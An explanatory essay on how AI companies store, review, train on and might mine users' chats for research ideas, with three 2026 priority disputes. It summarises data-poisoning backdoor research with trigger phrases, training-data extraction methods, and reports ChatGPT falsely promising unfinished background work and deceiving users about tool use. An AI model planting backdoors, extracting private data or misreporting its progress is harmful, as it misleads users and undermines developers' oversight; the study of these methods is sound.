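# Whether AI companies may search users' chats for research ideas, and how that differs from training on them

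## What can a company do with a chat once it is stored?

Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), store users' conversations, some of which contain unpublished research. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users were sending nearly 8.4 million messages a week on advanced science and mathematics by the end of 2025, up from 5.7 million at the start of that year. In 2026, disputes with OpenAI and Anthropic drew public attention to whether a company may search such conversations for promising research directions, and how that would differ from training a model on them. No public evidence shows that a company has taken a user's idea this way. There is much better documentation of what companies can do with stored conversations and what they openly say they do.

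Suppose a mathematician has proved a lemma (a smaller result she needs to prove a larger theorem) and has told nobody about it. She pastes the proof into a chatbot and asks whether the second step holds. She has a consumer account, meaning one under the company's standard public terms, and has never changed the settings. The company now has a transcript, which is the stored record of the exchange, including any files she uploaded.

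### Storage and safety review

How long the transcript lasts depends partly on her. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), a ChatGPT conversation stays until the user deletes it. OpenAI then removes it within 30 days, unless it must keep the conversation for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified it and detached it from the account. De-identified data has been stripped of names and account details, but its content may still reveal who wrote it. For example, someone who works in the same area of mathematics might well guess whose lemma it is.

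The other companies have similar exceptions. Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months by default, but according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), it keeps for up to three years any chat that a human reviewer has looked at, even if the user deletes everything else. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* lists periods from 30 days after deletion to five years, the longest being for de-identified chats that the user has allowed into training. Anthropic can also keep a chat for two years if its safety software flags it as a violation. The mathematician can therefore be fairly sure that deleting a chat removes her own copy, but less sure that it removes the company's.

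A company can use software to scan the transcript for misuse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools that look for signs that a user is breaking the rules. When these tools flag something, trained staff assess it in context and judge the user's conduct, which sometimes leads to a ban. A lemma in number theory is unlikely to be flagged, but an unpublished protocol in virology might be, and then a person would read it.

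Safety is also one of the main reasons companies give for storing conversations. Anthropic has argued that its software can detect espionage or extortion campaigns only by comparing many requests. In 2026 it required 30 days' storage for its strongest models, even for companies that could previously choose to have nothing stored. It dropped the rule within three months, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, shortly after OpenAI announced a way to monitor for misuse without keeping prompts and answers. If OpenAI's method works as described, safety review needs less storage than Anthropic's rule implied.

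### Human review

OpenAI says authorised staff or outside contractors may open a user's content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, to improve the models. It logs every access.

Google says more specifically that its reviewers judge whether a reply was poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest a better one. In the chat about the lemma, a reviewer has to follow the second step to judge whether the chatbot was right about it, so the best reviewer would be another mathematician. Google detaches chats from accounts before sending them to contractors, and tells users not to enter anything confidential that they would not want a reviewer to see.

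Anthropic explains who can see users' chats on two help pages. On one, it writes that its employees cannot access conversations by default, except when the user shares one as feedback or when a safety team has to enforce the usage rules. The other, *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, covers users who have allowed their chats to be used to improve the models. A small number of people who work on training may see those chats, after software has removed the link to the user's ID.

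Business accounts are covered by negotiated or commercial contracts with stricter data terms. Under Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, eligible business customers receive a record each time an Anthropic employee views their stored data. The mathematician does not receive these records because she has a consumer account.

### Training use

Training use means using transcripts, or data made from them, to change a model's weights, the large set of numbers that, together with some code, make up the model. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates the first stage, pretraining, with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model predicts the next word, badly at first, and after each prediction the training software adjusts the weights a little so that likely continuations get higher odds. The software repeats this over an enormous amount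 of text.

Fine-tuning is the same kind of adjustment on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training adjusts the weights to make answers like those more likely. This can reinforce habits nobody meant to reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' odd habit of mentioning goblins in metaphors to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The reward favoured answers that mentioned goblins, and the habit spread to answers where that personality was switched off.

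OpenAI may train on conversations from consumer accounts unless the user sets a training opt-out, the account setting that tells a company not to train on new conversations. Even then, if the user gives one reply a thumbs up or thumbs down, the entire conversation can be used for training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI does not train on conversations from business accounts by default. Since 2025, Anthropic has asked its consumer users whether it may train on their chats, a change it announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*.

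Training on chats produces a new set of weights, and nobody can open them and look up a lemma from someone's chat. It is hard to know how much of a single conversation the weights retain, and the companies' public wording does little to answer the question. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, complains about this in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). He asks what it means for a lab to use someone's data "to improve model performance", and whether work typed into ChatGPT could help a later model solve the same problem for somebody else.

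### Evaluation use, bulk analysis and product decisions

A company can also use transcripts for evaluation, which means testing how a model behaves without changing its weights. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to improve models. The researchers cut a conversation off after one of the user's messages and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A second model then graded that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The researchers published only overall rates.

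If the mathematician's chat were in that sample, a newer and probably stronger model would also try to answer her question, and its answer would stay on OpenAI's machines for a while. The graders check that answer for misconduct, and the procedure doesn't involve judging whether the mathematics is new.

In bulk analysis, software sorts and summarises many transcripts to show patterns of use. Clio, a system Anthropic built for this, groups similar conversations and gives each group a title and a short description. Analysts see the descriptions and never need to open the conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). OpenAI's figure of 8.4 million messages a week came from a similar analysis of a random sample of anonymised chats.

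Companies use results like these to make decisions about products. OpenAI found that the "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins, which helped it find the faulty reward, and it later retired the personality. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for academic researchers* combines an analysis of how scientists use the company's tools with an offer of free access for researchers. The companies state broad purposes for using data. OpenAI reserves the right to use personal data to develop its services and "conduct research", and Google reserves the right to use it to develop new services. Google also says that a user's Gemini settings do not control whether it turns chats into anonymised data for improving its services.

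### How an idea could travel

A company could also mine stored chats for ideas, which means having people or software search transcripts for problems, methods or results that the company then pursues itself. Unlike the other uses, mining is designed to find out what the mathematician has discovered. Mining involves both searching for ideas and pursuing them, so a contractor who reads the lemma to grade a reply has not mined it, and neither has a company that happens to be working on the same theorem for its own reasons.

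The simplest way for the lemma to leave the transcript is for a reviewer or support engineer to read the chat, understand it and remember it. With millions of technical messages a week, an employee is unlikely to come across any particular lemma by accident, but is much more likely to find it if they already know whose chats to look for. That kind of lookup is also the easiest to trace afterwards, provided the access logs are complete and someone outside the team checks them.

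A company could instead have a language model search transcripts and list every open problem on which a user seems to have made progress. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a similar existing system, in which models search ChatGPT conversations at scale for the chatbot's mistakes, explain what went wrong and quote the evidence. Such a system could be instructed to look for advances in users' mathematics, but it is much less clear whether it could tell a real advance from a confidently stated error. There is no public evidence that any company has tried this.

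The lemma could also reach other people through training. If the company trains on the transcript, a later model might become slightly more likely to suggest the same step when a stranger, or one of the company's own researchers, asks about the same theorem. This is not mining for ideas, because nobody has searched for anything. Access logs would not show that the lemma had been passed on, and the company might not know.

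OpenAI drew this line itself in September 2026, after its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and a mathematician working on related problems asked whether it had used his sessions. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company wrote that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". On training it was more careful. It called it unlikely that de-identified data from his and his co-author's use of its products had helped improve its models, but said it could not rule this out. (It later gave the press a more strongly worded statement, as Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reported.)

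A company can also get a research lead from a rumour, without any transcript. By OpenAI's account, it heard on September 1 that two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, had been solved. Partly because of that, it set its newest model to work on all the open ones. About 88 hours later, around 10,000 agents working at once had produced its Navier–Stokes proof. Nobody has pointed to any mathematics in the rumour, but it suggested that a solution might be within reach, which is a good reason to spend money on looking for one. Willison compares this to computer security, where hearing that a program has an unpatched flaw can now be enough for somebody's agents to find it. He estimated the cost of OpenAI's whole effort at about $15 million, based on a released model's public prices.

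This makes it hard to infer anything from timing. If a company announces the mathematician's theorem a week after she typed in her lemma, it may have read her chat or heard that she was about to give an interesting talk. The two can also mix, since a reviewer could reveal only that someone has solved the problem, without repeating any of the proof.

### Ideas about the model and the user's own ideas

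Taken literally, the definition of mining for ideas covers a practice that OpenAI describes openly. Sheahan's judges look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, because those were about twice as likely to contain breaches of the company's published rules for its models. In one, a user asked ambiguously for a spreadsheet macro, and ChatGPT's code deleted entire rows of data. In another, ChatGPT kept promising to finish a job in the background, which it couldn't do, while the user waited for hours. Sheahan wants such finds to expose gaps in OpenAI's research and prompt new safety work, and the company does pursue the research ideas it gets this way.

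Few people would object that this steals an idea, though they might object on privacy grounds. The user who lost the data supplied evidence of a fault in OpenAI's product. She was not planning to publish on the fault, loses nothing when OpenAI studies it, and benefits if the company fixes it.

Nearly all of this is reversed for the lemma. The mathematician did the work, and much of its value to her lies in being first, which she permanently loses if somebody else publishes it. The same goes for a biologist with a drug target or a founder with a plan for a company. The firm that stores the chat may also be a competitor. OpenAI told academics in the summer of 2026, "Our strategy is not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention", but within weeks it had its agents working on every open Millennium Prize problem.

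The usual privacy protections also work very differently in the two cases. A fault in the model tends to show up in thousands of chats, so a company can study it from summaries without knowing who the users are. The lemma is in only one chat, so reporting only broad patterns would probably leave it out, which protects the mathematician. Removing her name from the transcript protects her much less, because a rival would want the mathematics and wouldn't need her name.

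Whether a company may use an idea from a stored chat depends on whose idea it is, even when the idea is about AI. Suppose a machine-learning researcher uses a chatbot to work out a new training method. The method is still the researcher's own, though it concerns AI systems and perhaps the model that is answering, and the company storing the transcript is about as well placed as anyone to use it.

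## What happened in the 2026 disputes over unpublished research?

In August and September 2026, researchers in three fields asked whether an AI company's new result drew on unpublished work they had typed into that company's product. Two of the disputes are with OpenAI over mathematics, and one is with Anthropic over biology. None of the researchers claims to have proof, and both companies deny that the people who produced the results looked at the chats.

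### The Navier–Stokes proof

The prize question about the Navier–Stokes equations is roughly whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the speed somewhere becomes infinite within a finite time. The official problem statement has four versions, A to D. Proving A or B would show that flows always stay smooth. Proving C or D, which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, would show that they can blow up. The force has to be smooth because an infinitely strong force could easily make the fluid blow up.

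Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had spent several years constructing blow-ups with rough forces. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, set out to construct them with smooth forces. In a statement, Buckmaster describes this as a purely personal collaboration. He says they used several AI models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and put all their drafts into Codex "for the whole of this project".

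Progress was slow for most of a year. On August 15, they proved blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity (a fluid's internal friction). A week later they had verified the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They had not solved the prize problem itself, but they believed they had solved a version of it with weaker viscosity.

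OpenAI began training a new internal model on August 28. Its agents started work on September 1, after the rumour about the Millennium Prize problems, and reached their Navier–Stokes proof on September 5.

On September 3, while OpenAI's agents were running, Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at the company. A rumour was going round that Anthropic had solved a major problem, and Alpöge had received tips that somebody had passed information about their progress to OpenAI. Buckmaster wanted OpenAI to know that the work was his and Alpöge's, not Anthropic's. The OpenAI mathematician replied the same day that details would be useful "to avoid competing here", and offered computing power. In the passage Buckmaster quotes, the OpenAI mathematician did not mention that the company's agents were already working on the Millennium problems.

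The two sides give different dates for the next contact. OpenAI writes that it realised only later whom the rumour was about, and that it approached the pair after it finished checking its proof on September 6. Buckmaster says OpenAI had already asked on September 4 to meet that day.

They spoke twice on September 6, and Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, joined them. Buckmaster learned that an internal model had proved versions C and D. The word "forced" was "a bright red flag" to him, because he knew of almost nobody else taking that route. The story of how the model had found the proof also changed during the call. At first he heard that OpenAI had simply given the model the problem statement. Later he learned that a whole team had worked on the problem, starting with the unforced version and trying easier problems first, and that they had used Codex to write the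 prompt they showed him.

Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on his Codex sessions or had access to them. OpenAI's side told him the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and, he writes, got no answer.

Much of the public argument was about credit and manners. Buckmaster says that Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship, and that when Buckmaster threatened to go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, and told Wired that OpenAI had not used the pair's prompt or proofs to prompt its models. OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement that would have recognised the pair's priority. Knowing who is right about the calls would tell us little about whether the Codex drafts reached the model.

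### How much the overlap in method proves

The red flag is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the four official versions allow a force, and OpenAI says it gave the different versions to separate groups of agents. Some agents would therefore have looked for a forced blow-up without a hint from anyone. The agents could also read a cached copy of the internet, which presumably included the papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on the two men's work, and Scientific American also traces the OpenAI agents' approach to them.

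Buckmaster replies that nobody arrives at this direction in a few days by giving a model the problem statement. That would be a good argument if OpenAI had given one model one prompt, but it is less convincing for thousands of agents that had several versions of the problem, access to the literature and, partway through, their own solution to a related problem. The related problem also concerned the Euler equations. OpenAI's agents solved the version without an outside force, while Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the version with one. OpenAI cites this difference as a sign that the work was independent. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the two approaches "appear to be different", which Buckmaster disputes.

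Buckmaster writes that he does not know whether OpenAI used his data and that he is "not accusing anyone of anything". But Joseph Perla, who runs a company that makes OpenAI-compatible software, told Axios that all the labs "read your chats and copy ideas" every day. Smithsonian Magazine repeated the quotation, which came with no evidence. In a commentary published on September 13, *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, Popular AI (2026) found no proof that the pair's private work had trained the model.

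### How OpenAI's answer on training changed

OpenAI has publicly given two different answers to the question Buckmaster could not get answered on the call. On Tuesday, September 8, it said it could not rule out that de-identified data had an effect, though it thought this unlikely. Smithsonian Magazine reported that on Wednesday evening OpenAI told the New York Times "categorically" that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not have influenced the system "in any way, including training".

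OpenAI's wording changed from "unlikely" on Tuesday to "impossible" on Wednesday, but the second claim was narrower, so both can be true. Tuesday's statement covered both mathematicians, all of OpenAI's products and any period, while Wednesday's covered only Buckmaster, Codex and the time since about July 9.

OpenAI did not say what the new wording was based on. Someone may have checked Buckmaster's account settings or contract, or the date when the model's training data ended. The two-month limit makes the account a less likely explanation. If he had opted out or used a business account from the start, OpenAI could probably have ruled out training on his prompts for the whole project, and it had good reason to do so. The limit fits better with a training cut-off, because conversations after that date would have come too late to be included. This is a guess, and he may instead have changed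 a setting or a contract in July.

The most valuable material, the Euler proof of August 15, falls well within the two months, so if OpenAI is right, the breakthrough did not reach its model through Buckmaster's prompts. The question remains open for the earlier months, much of which the pair spent working through the literature and improving preliminary results. Drafts from then would have shown which approach they had chosen, though not how to complete it. OpenAI's later answer also does not cover Alpöge, who may have had his own Codex sessions.

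Live Science points out that it is unclear whether Buckmaster used Codex as a consumer or under an enterprise agreement. The difference matters because OpenAI does not train on data from business accounts by default. This is one of the few open questions Buckmaster could answer himself, but he has said only that he pays OpenAI a large bill out of his research funds, which could be true of either kind of account.

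Outsiders depend on OpenAI for the rest. The company says it offered to show the pair all the prompts it had used. The prompts would show whether staff had given the agents someone else's ideas, but not what the model had learned in training. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation into how the work began.

### The non-sofic group

OpenAI's other dispute, which is about groups, had started a month earlier but drew attention only after the Navier–Stokes announcement. In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations, such as the turns of a Rubik's cube, in which any two combine to make another and each has an inverse that undoes it. A group is sofic if shuffles of finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes. For 27 years nobody knew whether every group is sofic.

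On August 1, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had settled ten open problems, and one result was a group that is not sofic. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI's Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician's Private ChatGPT Conversations?* reports that the decisive step built on methods that Andreas Thom, a group theorist at TU Dresden, had published with Gábor Kun. OpenAI acknowledged that it had relied heavily on their earlier work.

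Thom had also been using ChatGPT for unpublished work. He and a colleague in Dresden had spent months using it to work on extensions of his research with Kun and on a problem about expanders, which are networks that have few links but are very hard to break apart. Soon after the announcement, he emailed Bubeck and Mark Sellke, another OpenAI researcher. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that he asked whether those conversations had entered the training data and whether the system could access them while it worked on the proof.

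Thom says Sellke replied in one line that this had not happened. Thom thinks the reply dealt only with direct access. In September, after OpenAI admitted it could not rule out that Buckmaster's data had an effect, he wrote on Mastodon that the reply had been unjustifiably broad and, in hindsight, dishonest.

Whether "dishonest" is fair depends on what Sellke thought he was being asked. If he meant only that no person or agent had opened Thom's chats, he may well have been right, but he left the half of the email about training unanswered. If he also meant that OpenAI had not trained on the chats, he was claiming to know something about Thom's data that OpenAI said a month later it did not know about Buckmaster's, though he may have checked. Thom has asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial, and an answer would show which of these explanations is correct.

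OpenAI could have trained on whatever Thom typed in before June 29, when he switched training off, about a month before the announcement. This was probably a good part of the work, which had gone on for months. It is not publicly known whether any of it entered OpenAI's training data, or did so in time for Astra.

Thom is suspicious mainly because of the method. Most researchers preferred an approach using quantum games, so he was surprised that Astra took the approach he had taken with Kun. He was also struck by how well OpenAI had mastered the details, according to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The Verge. But he and Kun had published their approach, and a model with access to the literature might well try it even though it was unfashionable. A step in Astra's proof that appeared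 in the ChatGPT sessions but in no paper would be much better evidence. As far as is publicly known, Thom has not pointed to one.

Thom also argues that de-identification would not have protected his ideas. He wants OpenAI to disclose the relevant datasets and the terms on which it uses them, because only the company can establish what they contain. OpenAI had not responded publicly to his posts by September 10 and does not seem to have done so since.

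### The enzyme system

The third dispute began on September 23. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduced a biology research group formed that spring and its first result. Claude agents had searched DNA data and found an unusual enzyme system in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA, and it comes with a series of repeated DNA sequences. Anthropic compares this layout to CRISPR, the bacterial system behind gene editing. The company calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases, and does not yet know what it does.

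Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He first found them in 2022 in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes, and the group nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons". The group had published nothing about them. But it had regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of that report, adds that Mestre thinks Anthropic's finding matches his group's work. He said he was concerned that Anthropic used the information "to train future versions of the models".

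Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system", but Mestre's complaint is about unpublished work. Anthropic addressed that complaint by saying that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that the company's molecular biology team has no access to them.

The assurance about access matters because some people who work on training at Anthropic may see chats that users have allowed the company to use. Anthropic describes the new group as a single team that does everything from training Claude in biology to running experiments. Without a barrier, the people best placed to recognise Mestre's enzymes could also have been allowed to read about them.

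On training, this denial is much broader than either of OpenAI's because it covers every user and has no time limit. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's consumer terms. Since August 2025, Anthropic has asked consumers for permission to train on new or resumed chats and coding sessions on its Free, Pro and Max plans, according to the technology site techyes. Services under commercial terms, such as Claude for Work and Claude for Education, are exempt, according to iphonewalle (2025). In 2026 Anthropic's privacy policy still allowed the company to train on users' messages and Claude's answers. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such policies, notes that this applied even after a user opted out, if the user had sent feedback on a conversation or Anthropic had flagged it for safety review.

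So for about a year before the announcement, Anthropic had permission to train on the chats of consumers who had not opted out. It may not have used that permission, and even if it did, there may be no contradiction. "Claude" could mean the model that ran the search, whose training data may have excluded these chats. "User transcripts" could mean only the raw conversations, not data derived from them, which OpenAI was careful to mention. Or Anthropic may have meant only the training that taught Claude biology. If it meant that no Claude model had ever learned from any user's chat, it would be strange that it asked for permission and then didn't use it for a year. Anthropic could clear this up by naming the model and saying what its training data included.

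It is also unclear whether the terms allowed training on Mestre's chats. His group may have had a commercial account or opted out. He says the group knew about the repeats "more than one year ago", which is about when the new terms took effect. Anthropic said it would not train on older chats unless the user resumed them, so much of what the group typed before then may have been excluded from training.

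An independent discovery is quite plausible. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the underlying enzyme, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that a Stanford team had found a system "in some ways similar". Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times, "Many of us know about these systems." That weakens Anthropic's claim to a discovery, but it also makes a leak less necessary as an explanation. If several laboratories had noticed these systems, about 950 agents searching DNA data for 21 hours might have found them too.

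If staff had carried an idea over from Mestre's chats, it would most likely appear in the instructions they gave the agents. Anthropic's technical report describes a first phase in which the search ran "without human intervention" and a second in which the authors directed the analysis, so the initial prompt is the thing to check. Like OpenAI's prompts, it would show what the staff contributed but not what the model had learned.

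The table sets out where each case stands on the ways an idea could have travelled.

| Case | Staff or agents reading the chats | Influence through training | Routes that need no chats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI denies it | OpenAI calls it impossible for Buckmaster's Codex prompts since about July 9, 2026; earlier months remain open | The rumour, the official problem statement, and the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa |
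| Non-sofic group | Sellke denied it by email | No clear answer; Thom opted out only on June 29, 2026 | Published work by Thom and Kun |
| Enzyme system | Anthropic says its molecular biology team has no access | Anthropic denies it, without naming a model or a period | DNA data, and earlier studies of the enzyme |

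## What do training and evaluation take from a conversation?

A company can train a model on a conversation in several quite different ways, and how much the model could have learned from the researchers' chats depends on which one the company used.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since left, compared several uses of users' data in a post on X in September 2026. His main concern was regurgitation, where a model repeats one user's text to another. He thought this risk was high if a company trains a model to predict the words its users typed, a practice he called improper. He thought the risk was low if the company only uses their prompts to teach a smaller model, which he said some companies probably do. He also thought it was low if the company turns users' sessions into reinforcement-learning tasks, but added that this can extract a customer's intellectual property. Learning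 from explicit ratings seemed benign to him, but uploading a programmer's coding environment and history of changes did not.

Regurgitation is a serious concern for passwords. Willison once asked someone at OpenAI what would happen if an API key, a kind of password for software, ended up in one of his Codex sessions. The person said the company takes great care to stop models from repeating such things, but didn't say how. A training method that prevents regurgitation could protect passwords and still harm the mathematician with the unpublished lemma, because a rival could use her idea without seeing any of her text.

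### Predicting the user's own words

The most direct way to train on a transcript is to treat it like any other pretraining text. If the mathematician's proof is 3,000 tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word), it produces about 3,000 small corrections to the weights, each of which makes the model more likely to produce that proof.

A company can reduce this by training the model to write only the chatbot's side of the conversation, with the user's messages serving as context. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026), researchers used models that can fill in gaps anywhere in a text. They fine-tuned these models on both sides of each conversation instead of one, to test whether someone who knows the reply could recover the private prompt.

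Leaving out the user's messages does not fully protect the mathematician. A good answer to "does the second step hold?" usually restates the step and explains why it works. A model trained on that answer is still trained to write her argument, though in the chatbot's words.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a text a model has retained. Chatbots seldom reproduce training data under standard tests, but *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how a researcher fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface to weaken the tendencies that keep it from reciting. The model then produced pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training.

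Even unrelated training can have this effect. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters (weights), on facts unrelated to anyone's private data. Afterwards it produced more of the personal details it had memorised, but no more of the researchers' decoys, so the increase was not just the result of more guessing. If the mathematician asks a chatbot for her lemma and gets nothing back, the model may still have memorised it.

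A newspaper article, though, probably appears on many websites, and models are much more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data, according to AVID, a database of AI failures. A model is much less likely to memorise a lemma that she pasted in once. A long project falls in between because its drafts repeat the same construction, though a company that removes near-duplicates from its data would remove some of that repetition.

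### Teaching one model with another's answers

In distillation, a company collects prompts, has a large model answer them, and trains a smaller model on the answers. As Lu explains in *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), it does this because small models are cheaper to run and, with good training, often beat larger general models in their own field. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, model-written answers have largely replaced human-written ones as training examples for following instructions. The company still wants a realistic range of questions from its users.

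The mathematician pasted in a proof, which revealed more than if she had only asked whether anything is known about a certain equation. The large model's answer may well explain the proof. If so, the small model learns from an explanation of her lemma. Schulman is probably right that her wording is unlikely to reappear in a model's output, but the small model could still learn her idea.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found that a surprising amount can pass from model to model. They used the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public. They gave it only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it wrote both a question and an answer. They repeated this a million times and compared the results with the 939,000 examples in one of the model's fine-tuning sets.

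The comparison used embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In one case, the model had reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic problem and its solution, but with different wrong options. The similarity between the two texts' embeddings was 0.986 out of 1. A character-by-character comparison gave 0.699, well below the 0.9 that researchers commonly require to call a text memorised. Barbero and colleagues estimate that character matching would have missed at least nine tenths of what they extracted.

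They then trained a smaller OLMo model on about 930,000 of these extracted examples. It scored 78% on a set of school-level maths problems, compared with 74% for a model they trained on the original data. It did much worse at following detailed instructions, scoring 50% against 66%. They conclude that distilling a model amounts, in part, to training on that model's training data.

This means a company could truthfully say that it did not train a particular model on users' chats, even if an older model that did learn from chats wrote some of the newer model's training data. Nothing public suggests that this happened in any of the three disputes. Memorisation was also easier in the experiment than it would be for an unpublished lemma, because the examples that the model remembered best tended to closely resemble others in its training data.

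### Turning sessions into exercises

For reinforcement learning, a company needs tasks and a way to score attempts at them, and users supply both. When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix something, the code at the start of the session is the task, and the company can use the tests that pass at the end to check whether a new attempt has succeeded. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* credits carefully selected user data with allowing Cursor and Windsurf, two makers of coding tools, to train their own competitive models without the resources of a large lab.

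A mathematician's session would be just as easy to turn into an exercise if she works in Lean. The exercise is to prove the statement she was working on, and Lean checks the proof.

Schulman expects little regurgitation here because models memorise poorly under reinforcement learning. A model that writes a 3,000-token proof gets one score for the whole attempt, whereas training it to predict the same text would give it 3,000 corrections. The reward also applies to text the model wrote, not to the user's text. The 2025 survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* cites earlier work that found minimal evidence of models memorising reinforcement-learning data, but adds that research on this is limited.

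Barbero and colleagues prompted a model with 7 billion parameters, which its developers had trained by reinforcement learning on public maths questions, and it repeated some of those questions word for word. Some questions were about a million times more likely to appear than in the model it started from, with odds of one in 100,000 rather than one in 100 billion. This surprised the researchers, who could not say what caused it.

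In research, the question is often the valuable part. An exercise that asks for a proof of the mathematician's lemma reveals that the lemma is worth proving, and the model then practises until it finds a proof. That proof would be in the model's own words, so a search for her text would find nothing. In a case like hers, exercises could easily carry over more from the conversation than distillation does, even though Schulman considers the risk of regurgitation low for both. There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has built exercises from mathematicians' sessions.

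### Learning only from ratings

When a user gives a reply a thumbs up, the company can use the rating to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answers people will like. The chatbot then writes new answers, and the company uses the reward model's scores for them to train the chatbot. The chatbot doesn't train on the reply the user rated.

In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested whether private text used to train a reward model can show up in the output of the model trained with it. They invented 100 personal-looking file paths, each containing a person's name and a project, and put each one into about 15 examples of code. They labelled those examples as good so that the reward model would learn to score such paths highly. They then used the reward model to train Gemini Nano-1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters,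 and checked whether it wrote the paths itself. They also tested whole lines of code from other examples. They found that the final model was unlikely to memorise the reward model's training data.

If the model had already memorised something during ordinary fine-tuning, though, it usually retained it after the reinforcement learning. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on pairs of better and worse answers, which led to more memorisation. The test counted only near-copies, so it would have missed a habit or an approach the model had learned more loosely.

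Rating a single reply in ChatGPT can release the whole conversation for training. The mathematician's thumbs up could therefore also make the lemma available to the other methods, though she may think she is only giving an opinion.

### One ten-millionth of the training data

Suppose a long project produces drafts of 2 million tokens, and all of them end up in a training corpus of 20 trillion tokens. That is a realistic size for a corpus, since the RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* gives a usual range of 5 to 50 trillion or more. The drafts make up one ten-millionth of the corpus, but that small share does not prove that they made no difference.

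Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, give a good reason to resist this. They studied how many documents an attacker would need to add to the training data to plant a hidden behaviour. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned this pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish.

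They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 of these documents scattered through the data. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Its success depended on the number of these documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

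For the largest model, the 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. The project's drafts in the example look negligible by share, at one-sixteenth of that percentage, but they contain nearly five times as many tokens, which looks like plenty.

The same thing happened in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean ones as with 1,000.

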